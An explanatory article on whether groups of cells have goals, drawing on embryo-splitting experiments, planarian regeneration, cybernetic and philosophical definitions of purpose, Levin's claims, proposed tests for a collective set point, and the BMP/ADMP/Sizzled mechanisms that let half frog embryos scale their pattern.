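# Do groups of cells have goals? The evidence from embryos, regenerating flatworms and xenobots

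## What are the experiments, and why do they raise the question of goals?

Developmental biologists study how a single cell becomes an animal, and regeneration researchers study how some animals replace lost parts. In both fields, experimenters have removed, separated or rearranged cells and found that the cells still produced an orderly body. Four of these cases are the main reason for asking whether a group of cells can have a goal.

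In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch shook two-celled sea urchin embryos until the cells separated. He expected half-larvae but got small, complete larvae, as Kearl recounts in *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*.

Planarians are small freshwater flatworms. When one is cut into pieces, each piece regrows and remodels what it needs to become a whole worm. A tail piece grows a head, and a head piece grows a tail. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, uses this example in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022).

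Hydra is a tube-shaped freshwater polyp a few millimetres long, with a mouth and tentacles at one end and a sticky foot at the other. Researchers can break it up into single cells and press the cells into a clump. Over the next few days the cells sort themselves into an inner and an outer layer, and the clump sprouts tentacles and turns into one or more working polyps.

The last case starts with the animal cap, a piece of tissue from the top of an early frog embryo. On its own in a dish, it rounds up into a ball of skin covered in cilia, the tiny beating hairs that a tadpole also has on its skin. The beating can drive the ball through the water, and moving constructs of frog embryo cells are known as xenobots. While the urchin, flatworm and hydra cells all form an animal that already exists in nature, the frog cells form something that is not a stage in the life of a frog.

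### How one cell becomes a body

A fertilised egg first divides many times, with little growth, into smaller cells called blastomeres. *From spiral cleavage to bilateral symmetry*, a study of the annelid worm brain, explains that these divisions rely on proteins and messenger molecules the mother left in the egg, and that each blastomere can develop into fewer kinds of cell as division continues. In many animals the cells then form a hollow ball, the blastula. Part of its wall moves inward to form a layered embryo, the gastrula. The outer layer (ectoderm) gives rise to the skin and nervous system, the inner layer (endoderm) to the lining of the gut, and in most animals a middle layer (mesoderm) gives rise to muscle and other tissues.

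Most cells eventually specialise. A stem cell has not fully specialised. It can divide to make more stem cells, and its descendants can also become specialised cells. Some stem cells can make only one or two kinds of tissue, but the planarian's stem cells, called neoblasts, supply all the new tissue in the adult worm.

Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same DNA, and a muscle cell differs from a nerve cell because different genes are active in it. A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA. For most genes, the cell then uses that RNA as a template to make a protein. Proteins called transcription factors attach to the DNA and speed up or slow down the copying of particular genes. These proteins are themselves made from genes, so genes can switch each other on and off. For instance, two genes that suppress each other can hold a cell in one of two states long after the signal that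 pushed it there has gone.

Cells send these signals in several ways. A cell can release molecules that drift to other cells and bind to their receptors. Such a molecule is called a morphogen if its concentration determines what cells become. Other signals require cells to touch, because both the signal and its receptor sit in cell membranes. Cells also pull and push on each other, and stretching or squeezing a cell can change which of its genes are active. Every cell also keeps a voltage across its membrane by moving ions in and out. Neighbouring cells can be joined by channels called gap junctions, which let ions and small molecules pass, so a change of voltage in one cell can spread to the next.

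All of these routes are local in the sense that a cell responds only to conditions inside it and at its own surface. Distant events can still affect those conditions. For example, the concentration of a morphogen depends on the distance from its source, and a cell can use that information without access to the layout of the whole.

### Regulative and mosaic development

Development is regulative when an embryo that has lost, gained or rearranged cells still forms a normally proportioned animal. In mosaic development, an embryo that loses a cell also lacks the part that cell would have formed. The difference is clearest when an early embryo is cut in two, because a regulative embryo then forms two small, whole animals and a mosaic embryo forms two half animals. Sea urchins are the usual example of regulative development, and snails of mosaic development. *Molecular asymmetry in the cephalochordate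 embryo revealed by single-blastomere transcriptome profiling* attributes mosaic development to substances that sit in one region of the egg and pass only to the cells that inherit that region, and regulative development to signals between cells. Both mechanisms end by switching on certain genes.

The labels describe an embryo's response to a particular disturbance better than they describe a species. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of two-celled frog embryos with a hot needle. Bechtel and Richardson (1998) report in *Vitalism* that in about a fifth of cases the other cell went on developing and formed half an embryo, which made the frog embryo look like a mosaic. But the American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan later repeated the operation and got half an embryo if he left the egg undisturbed and a whole one if he turned it over. In 1910 Jesse McClendon showed that frog cells can also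 form whole embryos if the experimenter separates them instead of killing one.

Regulation also has limits. One cell of a two-cell mouse embryo can often develop to birth after the other has died. *Developmental Plasticity Is Bound by Pluripotency and the Fgf and Wnt Signaling Pathways* reports that single cells from four- or eight-cell embryos cannot develop beyond implantation on their own, though they can contribute to every tissue when combined with other embryos.

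Even the nematode *C. elegans*, whose cells divide in the same pattern in every individual, mixes the mosaic and regulative modes of development. Song and Villoutreix (2025), in *Assessing the relative contributions of mosaic and regulatory developmental modes*, combined data on the position, ancestry and protein content of its embryonic cells. They asked whether cells with similar levels of 266 transcription factors tended to be close relatives, a sign of the mosaic mode, or to have similar neighbours, a sign of the regulative mode. These levels correlated with ancestry in all five tissues they examined. The correlation with neighbours appeared earlier in skin and neurons than in muscle, and was never detected in the intestine. Because the embryos were undisturbed, these correlations can't show what a given cell would do if its neighbours were missing.

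### Equifinality and target morphology

Equifinality means reaching the same end state from different starting states or by different routes. Driesch's best example was *Tubularia*, a marine relative of hydra. When it loses its head, two rings of red lines, the beginnings of the new tentacles, appear inside the stem. Driesch cut away one of the two rings. Some animals kept the remaining ring, pushed out the unfinished head and then budded the missing part. Some dissolved the remaining ring and started again. Others split the one ring into two. All of them ended with a head. Driesch granted that hidden differences between the animals, perhaps in age or metabolism, must determine which route each one takes, and he would not treat equifinality alone as proof of anything beyond physics.

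A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells around a central channel. Newts with extra copies of their genome have larger cells, and fewer cells make up a tubule of the same form. When the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around itself, leaving the channel in the middle, as Pezzulo and Levin (2026) describe in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*.

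The target morphology is the form at which development or regeneration normally ends. The word "target" is unfortunate because it suggests that something is aiming. Here the term means only the usual endpoint, whether or not any cell or group of cells holds a record of it.

### Driesch's entelechy

In 1892 Driesch still expected a mechanical explanation of his larvae; he had not yet turned to vitalism, the view that life depends on something beyond physics and chemistry. In 1894 he published a model in which cells respond to stimuli from fixed points in the embryo, such as its poles. According to Bolduc's *On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (2023), Driesch's own experiments led him to abandon the model by 1899. In 1895 he had sliced sea urchin gastrulas across the middle. Each half healed and formed a gut that was smaller than usual but correctly proportioned, even though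 it had lost one of the poles.

The argument he put in its place is in *The Foundations of the Physiology of Development*, part of the Gifford Lectures that he gave in 1907–08. Driesch wrote the fate of a cell $X$ as

$$\text{fate}(X) = f(s, l, E)$$

where $s$ is the size of the whole, $l$ is the cell's position in it, and $E$ is whatever else makes the outcome typical of the species. Could $E$ be a machine? By a machine Driesch meant any specific arrangement of physical and chemical parts with a specific effect, and a machine that builds a three-dimensional body would need a definite structure in three dimensions itself. But almost any large enough piece of the early embryo can form a whole, so each such piece would have to contain the complete machine. The pieces overlap, and they come in all sizes. Every bit of the embryo would therefore have to be a different part of countless machines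 at once. Driesch found this absurd, concluded that $E$ was not physical, and called it entelechy, a word he took from Aristotle for something that "bears the end in itself".

Driesch's argument is weak where it assumes that a machine must be a fixed layout of unlike parts. If each cell carries the full set of instructions, and signals about position determine which ones it uses, then every piece has what it needs and no absurdity follows. Driesch had part of this answer in 1894, when he supposed that every nucleus contains everything required for development, but he lacked a way for the signals to rescale. He considered influences that spread inward from two fixed ends, and objected that they would build both ends at normal size and leave out the middle. That is a good objection to a simple gradient, but it doesn't rule out a better physical mechanism.

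His critics mostly attacked entelechy on other grounds. It had no location and could not be measured, so no experiment could count for or against it, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap complained that it yielded no new laws. Bechtel and Richardson write that vitalism now has no credibility, but that vitalists were often right about the failings of the mechanisms proposed in their day. Biologists continued to work on Driesch's problem. Hans Spemann repeatedly criticised entelechy but kept Driesch's description of the embryo at the centre of his research. His laboratory found a region of the newt embryo that can organise the tissue around it into a second embryo. In 1969 Lewis Wolpert restated the problem by asking how a row of cells could always form a French flag, however many cells there were and whichever ones were removed. He proposed that cells first acquire a position relative to reference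 points and then act on it.

### Levin's claim

Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, brings back the language of goals, but in a "non-magical, cybernetic" sense, in which a system has a goal if feedback drives it towards a particular state. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, and a system doesn't need to be conscious to have one. He claims that groups of cells have goals of this kind about anatomy. Pezzulo and Levin argue that single cells regulate only small things, such as their own metabolism, whereas cells that share electrical signals form networks that can store much larger set points (the values a control system acts to restore), such as the pattern of a whole limb. On this view, an axolotl, a type of salamander, is restoring such a set point when it regrows an amputated limb.

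Unlike entelechy, this proposal involves mechanisms that experimenters can manipulate, for example by blocking an ion channel or a gap junction to see whether the anatomy changes.

More recently, in *Ingressing Minds*, a 2025 preprint, Levin proposes that bodies act as interfaces to a non-physical space of patterns. In a post on his own site, *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he suggests that some of these patterns are set points. This brings him much closer to Driesch. The hypothesis about voltage doesn't depend on these ideas, so experiments on ion channels can support or refute it regardless.

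### Robustness, feedback and ownership

People who discuss purpose in cells tend to conflate three questions. Is the outcome robust, meaning that the cells reach the same form after a disturbance? Does feedback control it, meaning that something detects any deviation from that form and acts to reduce it? Does the controller belong to the group, or only to the individual cells?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so the outcome is robust, but nothing compares the marble's position with a set point. A thermostat in a heated room does make such a comparison. In a hotel with a separate thermostat in every room, feedback keeps the building's average temperature steady, but each thermostat controls only its own room and no device measures the average.

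Levin's definition requires feedback, but he adds that one can model such a system as having attractors, which are states it moves towards from many starting points. The marble fits that model too, so we can't infer feedback from a good fit. He also argues that the set point must belong to the collective, because the length of a limb or the layout of a face is not defined for a single cell. The hotel is a counterexample, since an average over rooms isn't defined for a single room either.

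He has more direct evidence from experiments that disturb the processes distinguishing the two sides of an early embryo. A side may then take on left or right identity at random, but all its cells take on the same one. The cells are clearly coupled, but it is less clear whether the region decides as a unit, because cells that simply copied their neighbours could produce the same uniform patch.

Driesch's larvae establish robustness but leave feedback and ownership open. A separated cell might form a whole larva through signalling that does not detect the loss of the other half. Even robustness is harder to judge in the ball of frog skin, because it has no counterpart in nature. Researchers must culture enough undisturbed balls to learn what they usually become before they can say that a disturbed one has recovered.

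## What would show that a group of cells has a goal?

### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between a present state and a goal, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

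Wiener and Bigelow worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to turn this idea into a definition. Their paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) first separated active behaviour, for which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition. Purposeful behaviour is also teleological if negative feedback controls it. In negative feedback, the difference between the object's present state and the final condition, called the error, determines what the object does next, and the object's response reduces the error.

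A torpedo that steers by signals from its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock is not, even though its maker had a purpose, because its movement has no final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues also describe a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees after the start can alter the movement. Engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, measurements of the result are used to correct the action. An embryo could likewise start well, make no corrections afterwards, and still develop into a normal animal nearly every time.

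The definition does not require the future to act on the present, because the error exists now. But it is harder to apply to anatomy. The torpedo's target already exists and gives off signals, while a limb that has not yet grown gives off none. If a salamander corrects its growing limb against the finished form, something already in its body must stand in for that form. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not have to say what that could be, because they deliberately left the internal structure of objects out of their analysis.

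### The ball in the bowl

Other writers looked for outward signs of a goal. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* reproduces the rules that the zoologist E. S. Russell listed in 1945 for what he called directive activity. One is that "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it", which he meant to cover the formation of bodies as well as behaviour. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* retells Gerd Sommerhoff's example of a rat that has learned to run through a maze to a food box. If someone floods the maze, the rat swims to the box, using quite different movements.

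Philosophers call this feature plasticity. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* takes the concept from a 1947 work by Richard Braithwaite. Ernest Nagel paired it with persistence. For him, a system is plastic if it can reach the goal by alternative paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. His standard example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on how much water the blood contains.

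A ball in a bowl is also plastic, and it is persistent because it rolls back when nudged. Nagel conceded that if such cases counted, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless. He therefore added that the disturbance and the correction must be linked by the way the system is built, not by a law of nature alone. In a steam engine, a Watt governor has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the steam supply. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

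Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, answers that the bowl is also a structure, and that smashing it breaks the link between disturbance and correction too. He goes through six versions of Nagel's extra condition and finds a counterexample or a fault in each. A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets the condition that several independent forces restore the state. A pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge meets the condition that the causal chain is long and indirect. In his view, the missing condition is value, since a steady level of water in the blood is good for the mammal, while nothing has to benefit when a ball comes to rest.

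Value seems the wrong criterion to add here, because a thermostat set to 40 °C in an empty house benefits nobody but still controls the temperature. Bedau's counterexamples do show that a system doesn't have a goal just because it is complex or involves many forces. *A Matter of Time*, by López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), similarly argues that stability is too permissive a criterion for agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour.

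### What an error signal adds

Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball as passive, because the energy that rolls it back came from the push. That criterion doesn't help with cells, because they supply the energy for almost everything they do.

The error signal is more useful. A simple thermostat responds to

$$e = r - m$$

where $r$ is the set point and $m$ is the sensor's reading. The ball obeys a similar equation for small displacements, because the force on it grows with its distance from the bottom. But $m$ is physically separate from the temperature of the room, and so it can be wrong. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heater switches off in a cold room. The same trick is impossible with the ball, because there is no reading between its position and the force on it. None of the six conditions that Bedau examines requires a reading of this kind.

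Feedback also fails in a characteristic way. A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects again and swings more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. These patients' hands shake more and more as they bring a glass to the mouth. A ball in a bowl also rolls past the bottom, but its swings can only shrink unless something pushes it again.

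The set point is easier to misread. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature a room will reach without immediately changing the room's temperature. But tilting a bowl also changes where a ball inside it will come to rest. A movable endpoint is therefore weak evidence of a goal unless something in the system compares the present state with that endpoint. If something does, a small change to one part redirects the whole process of correction. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin points out that an engineer who can rewrite the set point of such a system doesn't need to know how the system will reach it.

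A salamander regrows a hand if its limb is cut at the wrist, and the whole arm if the cut is near the shoulder. The limb is therefore plastic and persistent, but this doesn't establish an error signal. Cells at the stump might carry chemical marks of their position along the arm, and the wound might start a fixed sequence that produces whatever normally lies beyond that position. Such a sequence would produce the right limb from either cut and then stop, without comparing anything with a finished limb. To rule it out, researchers would have to add or remove tissue while the new limb was half grown and see whether later growth compensated. They would then have to find what carries the error signal and alter it to give a false reading.

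The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr would have called the limb goal-directed either way. On his account, which Okasha (2022) sets out in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, a process has a goal if an evolved programme guides it to an endpoint, and feedback only makes the process more precise. That standard doesn't distinguish mosaic from regulative development, because it counts both as equally goal-directed. Okasha also doubts that the genome is a programme, since gene activity depends so much on surrounding conditions.

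### McShea's fields

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, accepts the ball as goal-directed. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that things are persistent and plastic because they sit inside something larger that directs them. For example, a sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. The turtle needs its brain to follow the field, but the directional information comes from the field itself, which surrounds the turtle wherever it strays. In an embryo, a gradient of gene expression can be the field for the cells inside it. If a random change alters one cell's gene activity, the gradient can steer the cell back to its usual course. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) states explicitly that none of this requires intention at any level.

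Babcock and McShea count any extended physical structure as a field if it acts consistently on the things inside it. The Milky Way is a field for dung beetles, which use it to roll their dung in a straight line, and Arctic mosquitoes are a field for the caribou that move away from them. Babcock and McShea grant that this definition is permissive but reply that the concept of a mechanism is no less permissive. On their account, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the ball has very little of it because it is so simple. The account is consistent, but it lacks a scale for judging how goal-directed an embryo is.

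According to the theory, the directing field also always lies outside the thing it directs, although it may still be inside the body. In an embryo, the larger pattern guides the cells or tissues, so they are what is goal-directed. The embryo as a whole would be goal-directed only if something outside it guided it. This is nearly the reverse of the claim that the collective has a goal that its cells lack.

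The theory also doesn't explain what happens when the field is damaged. An intact gradient can correct a stray cell, but cutting an embryo in half cuts its gradients too, so the theory still has to explain how the signals rescale, which was Driesch's problem.

### Levin's space of possible anatomies

Levin describes how a body forms as a kind of navigation. Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, define a space as a collection of states with some measure of the distance between them. Each point in morphospace, the space of possible anatomies, is one arrangement of a body. An embryo moves through this space to the target morphology. An injury moves the animal to a different point, and regeneration moves it back.

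They judge the journey by a definition they credit to the psychologist William James: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." This is close to Russell's rule. Levin applies the definition to cells, organs and whole animals, and treats intelligence as a matter of degree that does not depend on having a brain.

*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (Levin, 2024) contrasts a bowling ball with a mouse on the same bumpy landscape. An observer who knows the slopes can predict the ball's path, but predicting the mouse's path also requires knowing something about its goals and how it models the landscape. The ball stops in the first hollow that holds it, while the mouse can climb out. Driesch's *Tubularia* sometimes did something similar to the mouse when it dissolved a half-made head and started again, temporarily moving further from a complete animal.

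One can draw any change of shape, even an ice cube melting, as a path through a space of shapes, so being able to draw such a path is not evidence of a goal. The evidence has to come from how cells respond to obstacles, preferably ones that the animal's ancestors never met. Fields and Levin's best example is a planarian in water containing barium, which blocks the channels that let potassium ions through cell membranes. The worm's head degenerates, but if the rest of the worm stays in the solution, it grows a new head that barium does not harm. Only a handful of gene transcripts differ between the two kinds of head. Planarians don't encounter barium in the wild, and their cells are replaced too slowly to try out changes at random and keep the ones that work.

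Nobody yet knows how the worms do this. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may respond to any disturbance of membrane voltage, whatever its cause, with the same evolved set of changes. If so, the worm would be using an old solution to an old problem, even though barium is new to it. We can also ask how new the obstacle is for tadpoles that develop largely normal faces from displaced organs.

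An animal can make a detour that looks planned by following a simple rule. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which loses sight of its prey while going round an obstacle. Experiments showed that the spider decides which way to move at each moment by using a rule of thumb based on the horizontal lines in its view.

### Objections to attributing goals

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, so perhaps the observer supplies the goal. Nagel, in a passage quoted in Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (2012), recalls that people before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed. He leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other behaviour has an objective basis. Okasha adds that the regrowth of a salamander's limb and the return of a salmon to its birthplace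 have quite different explanations. They may belong together only because both remind us of someone acting on purpose. Psychologists have found that people see purpose too readily from an early age.

Experiments can limit which goals an observer can plausibly attribute to a system. The philosopher Larry Wright discussed plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Light and oxygen normally vary together, so an observer can't tell which one the plankton respond to just by watching. An experimenter with a lamp can vary the light alone. Okasha corrects some of Wright's biology but agrees that light is the main cue. Experiments on anatomy can also separate variables that usually change together. The newts with enlarged cells are an example, and they show that whatever regulates the form of a kidney tubule does not simply keep the number of cells constant.

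Levin accepts that the observer matters. He and Fields treat statements about goals as engineering claims, to be judged by how much they help researchers predict and control what cells do. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* he adds that claims about cognition concern our models and not the system itself. This is a reasonable way to choose tools, but it makes the claim that cells have goals weaker than it sounds, because the same cells could also be following local rules. Whether a molecule or voltage carries an error signal is a narrower question, and the answer doesn't depend on which description a researcher finds useful.

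Another objection is that a system can have a goal it never reaches. A salmon may swim towards a stream that has dried up. The stream can send no signals and the salmon will never arrive, so neither feedback from the goal nor success in reaching it can explain why the swimming is directed there. Okasha thinks the best reply is to look for a state inside the system that represents the goal and that the system compares with its actual state. A thermostat in a house with a broken heater still registers that the room is too cold. By analogy, a tissue that can't regrow because a drug has stopped its cells dividing should keep registering that something is missing. Okasha is unsure whether this reply extends to development, because the inner state might have to be in the genome, and whether genes represent the adult form is controversial.

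The last complaint is that talk of goals leads to no new predictions. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that biologists often use "agency" as a label for behaviour they don't yet understand, in a way that no experiment could refute. Levin agrees that a framework is worthless if it only redescribes known results, and asks that his own be judged by the experiments it inspires. In one of these, researchers treated models of gene networks like animals in training and found several kinds of learning, including the kind Pavlov found in dogs.

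That is a success for the approach. However, as Okasha points out, a metaphor can suggest good experiments without being literally true. It can also mislead, as it would have done with *Portia*. Stronger support would come from an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. If the target morphology is a set point, changing it should alter what an animal regrows, even if the animal's body looked normal when the experimenter made the cut.

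### Five tests

A group of cells has a collective goal, in the strict sense, if the group detects departures from an end state and acts to reach that state, and no single cell in it does so alone. Tests 3 and 5 below can give direct evidence of this. The other three give weaker evidence or help to locate the set point.

1. **A wide range of starts.** Do the cells reach the same form when experimenters vary how much they remove, and from where? The starts that fail are worth recording too, because they show how far the ability extends. A ball in a bowl passes this test.

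2. **New routes after an unfamiliar disturbance.** Do the cells take different steps to the same form when they meet a problem that their ancestors are unlikely to have faced? A healed bite is poor evidence, because evolution could have supplied a fixed routine for bites. A thermostat fails this test, since all it can do is switch a heater on or off, so a failure does not rule out a goal.

3. **A measured error that drives the correction.** Is there a signal that varies with the distance from the final form, and does the correction follow the signal when an experimenter falsifies it? A tissue that is complete but gives a false reading of "incomplete" should start to grow. If it is incomplete but gives a false reading of "complete", it should stop.

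4. **A set point that can be changed separately from the present anatomy.** Babcock and McShea cite Levin's flatworms, which grew a second head after a disturbance of their electrical state and regrew two heads after every later cut. The worms already had two heads before those later cuts, so their existing anatomy could have been the cause. A cleaner case would be a worm that still has one head but will grow two when someone next cuts it.

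5. **Control that cannot be assigned to single cells.** Can a model in which each cell regulates only its own state and immediate surroundings reproduce the result, including the response to disturbances that the modeller did not use to build it? If it can, a collective goal is unnecessary. If it fails, researchers can interrupt the signals between cells and see whether the group loses control of its form while each cell still regulates itself. Passing would not require any new physics. The sensor, switch and heater of a thermostat system also control the temperature only when they are connected.

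None of these tests would show that the cells have conscious experiences. A thermostat passes tests 1, 3 and 4, and few people would conclude from this that it is conscious. Levin suspects that sentience is tied to the pursuit of goals, but that claim needs separate evidence.

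## How do disturbed embryos still form normal animals?

### Which halves become whole animals

Divided embryos formed normal animals in some classic experiments but not in others, and the failures reveal more about what the cells can detect.

Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo and left it attached to the living one. *Spemann's organizer and self-regulation in amphibian embryos* (De Robertis, 2006) traces experimental embryology back to this experiment. The surviving cell sometimes built only half an embryo. A separated frog cell can form a whole one, so the attached dead cell was apparently enough to prevent this. The survivors that built half embryos were not responding to the fact that half of the body was missing.

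In Driesch's sea urchin experiments, the descendants of a cell isolated at the two-cell stage first form a cup, which is half of a hollow ball. The edges of the cup then curl inwards and close to make a small complete ball (Timoshina and Zaraisky, 2026, *Embryonic scaling*). Cells isolated at the four-cell stage can also form whole larvae.

After the third division, the outcome depends on which cells stay together. The first two divisions run from the top of the egg to the bottom, so each of the four cells inherits material from both ends. The third runs across the embryo and leaves an upper and a lower tier of four cells each. If experimenters separate the tiers, they develop differently, and the upper tier usually becomes a ciliated ball with no gut. Half of the cells can form a normal animal only if they include, or can rebuild, whatever distinguishes one end of the embryo from the other.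 The older embryos that Driesch cut across the middle could develop more normally because each half already contained part of the gut.

Spemann found a similar limit in newts in 1903. He tightened a loop of baby hair around a dividing embryo until it split in two. The half containing the future back (the dorsal side) became a well-proportioned animal half the usual size. If the other half contained only the future belly (the ventral side), it became what Spemann called a belly piece, a rounded lump of belly tissue with no backbone or nervous system. Reversade and De Robertis (2005), in *Regulation of ADMP and BMP2/4/7 at Opposite Embryonic Poles*, got the same two outcomes when they cut embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* in half at the blastula stage, with at least 15 embryos in each group.

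Mouse embryos can adjust to extra cells as well as to missing ones. In 1961 the Polish embryologist Andrzej Tarkowski pressed pairs of eight-celled embryos together and obtained single mice with cells from both. These double embryos return to normal size soon after they implant in the womb. A frog embryo that develops from half an egg, by contrast, becomes a small tadpole with normal proportions. The mouse embryo can correct its size by growing faster or slower because its mother feeds it, while the frog embryo has only the material in the egg.

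Mammalian embryos well past the eight-cell stage can still split into separate embryos if each part keeps enough cells. Reversade and De Robertis point out that the nine-banded armadillo regularly produces four identical young from one blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that implants in the womb. Most human identical twins probably arise when the cluster of cells inside a blastocyst splits in two.

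### Why halving an embryo should spoil its pattern

Suppose that cells at one end of an embryo release a morphogen, which diffuses away from them and breaks down at a constant rate. At a distance $x$ from the source, its concentration is approximately

$$C(x) = C_0\, e^{-x/L_0}$$

where $C_0$ is the concentration at the source and $L_0$ is the distance over which the concentration falls to about 37% of its starting value.

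Suppose an embryo is 100 units long, with $L_0 = 50$, and cells become head where the concentration is above $0.37\,C_0$ and tail where it is below. The boundary lies at position 50, in the middle. If the embryo is cut to 50 units and nothing else changes, the concentration still falls to $0.37\,C_0$ at position 50, but that is now the far end, so every cell becomes head.

Weakening the source doesn't solve the problem. A boundary that forms at concentration $C_b$ lies at

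$$x_b = L_0 \ln\frac{C_0}{C_b}$$

so reducing $C_0$ by 39% moves the boundary from 50 to 25, where it belongs. But it moves every other boundary by 25 units too. If the original embryo also had boundaries at 30 and 70, they would end up at 5 and 45 when they should be at 15 and 35.

Halving $L_0$ puts all of them in the right place. But $L_0 = \sqrt{D/k}$, where $D$ measures how fast the morphogen diffuses and $k$ how fast it breaks down, and neither automatically changes with the length of the embryo. If $D$ stays the same, the morphogen would have to break down four times as fast to halve $L_0$. So something in the embryo must link the breakdown or movement of the morphogen to the size of the tissue.

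Timoshina and Zaraisky cite a mathematical proof that the pattern formed by reacting and diffusing molecules, in a system that nothing enters or leaves, can scale perfectly only if the concentration of at least one molecule changes with the system's size. A search through about 400,000 models of two common types gave the same result. Researchers can therefore look for a molecule whose concentration differs between large and small embryos.

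### How half a frog embryo makes a new belly

The pattern from back to belly in a frog embryo depends on bone morphogenetic proteins, or BMPs. In the embryo's outer layer, cells that receive a strong BMP signal become skin, and cells that receive little become brain and spinal cord. The signal is weakest on the back side because the organising region that Spemann's laboratory discovered, now called the Spemann organiser, releases a protein called Chordin, which binds to BMPs and keeps them away from their receptors.

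The organiser also releases ADMP, which is odd because the organiser is in the embryo's back and ADMP is a kind of BMP, a signal for forming belly. Reversade and De Robertis found that BMP signalling controls the back and belly sources in opposite ways. Strong signalling makes cells produce more BMP4, one of the ventral BMPs, and less ADMP and Chordin. Weak signalling has the reverse effect.

Cutting off the ventral half removes the main source of BMPs, so signalling falls and the organiser makes more ADMP. Close to the organiser, ADMP has little effect because Chordin binds to it. Further away, Tolloid enzymes cut up Chordin and release the ADMP. Signalling rises there and switches on the ventral genes, including the gene for BMP4, which then supports its own production. The recovering signal reduces production of ADMP and Chordin, and the system stabilises with a new belly opposite the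 old back.

To test this account, Reversade and De Robertis injected embryos with short synthetic strands that stop cells from making a chosen protein. Without BMP4 and BMP7, dorsal halves still developed almost normally, but without ADMP, much of their outer layer turned into nervous tissue. Ventral halves were unaffected by the loss of ADMP, but without BMP4 and BMP7 they grew longer and formed nervous tissue. So the cells of a ventral half can make some of the tissue it lacks, but strong BMP signalling normally prevents them from doing so.

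In whole embryos, blocking BMP2, BMP4 and BMP7 together made the future nervous system about five times as wide as usual but left some skin on the ventral side. Blocking ADMP as well turned the entire outer layer into nervous tissue. A graft from either the dorsal or the ventral side of a normal embryo could rescue these embryos. A graft of organiser restored skin only on the opposite side of the embryo, as expected if Chordin kept ADMP inactive near the graft.

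Reversade and De Robertis had not shown directly that ADMP travels across the embryo. Ben-Zvi and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling of the BMP activation gradient in Xenopus embryos*, presented evidence that Chordin carries BMPs towards the ventral side, where they are released. In their model, this transport and the repression of ADMP by BMP signalling are enough to explain how Spemann's small animals formed and why their proportions were correct.

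### How the gradient fits a smaller embryo

In *Scaling of Dorsal-Ventral Patterning by Embryo Size-Dependent Degradation of Spemann’s Organizer Signals* (2013), Inomata, Shibata and colleagues gave the central role in scaling to another protein, Sizzled. Ventral cells make Sizzled in response to BMP signals. It lasts a long time, spreads widely and inhibits the enzymes that cut up Chordin. An embryo that has lost its ventral half contains less Sizzled, so the enzymes destroy Chordin faster and it does not spread as far. In the equation above, less Sizzled means a larger $k$ for Chordin and therefore a smaller $L_0$.

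Ben-Zvi's group replied in *Scaling of dorsal-ventral patterning in the Xenopus laevis embryo* (2014) that both proposals are versions of one mechanism, expansion-repression. An "expander" molecule makes a morphogen spread further, and the morphogen stops cells from making the expander. In a large tissue, little morphogen reaches the far end at first, so the cells there keep making expander. The morphogen then spreads further until enough reaches those cells to stop production. Ben-Zvi's group had proposed ADMP as the expander, while Inomata and colleagues' results suggested Sizzled, and the two may work together.

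The original model needs the expander to be at nearly the same concentration everywhere, but later measurements in several tissues show that the concentrations of the likely expanders vary with position. Mosby and Hadjivasiliou (2026), in *Position-dependent feedback drives scaling and robustness of morphogen gradients*, also found that a uniform expander usually keeps only one boundary in proportion when the tissue doubles in length. This is because the expander changes both the concentration at the source and the reach of the gradient, and the two changes cancel out at only one position. Their revised model, in which the expander also slows its own breakdown, can scale the whole pattern, but only for a narrower range of diffusion and reaction rates.

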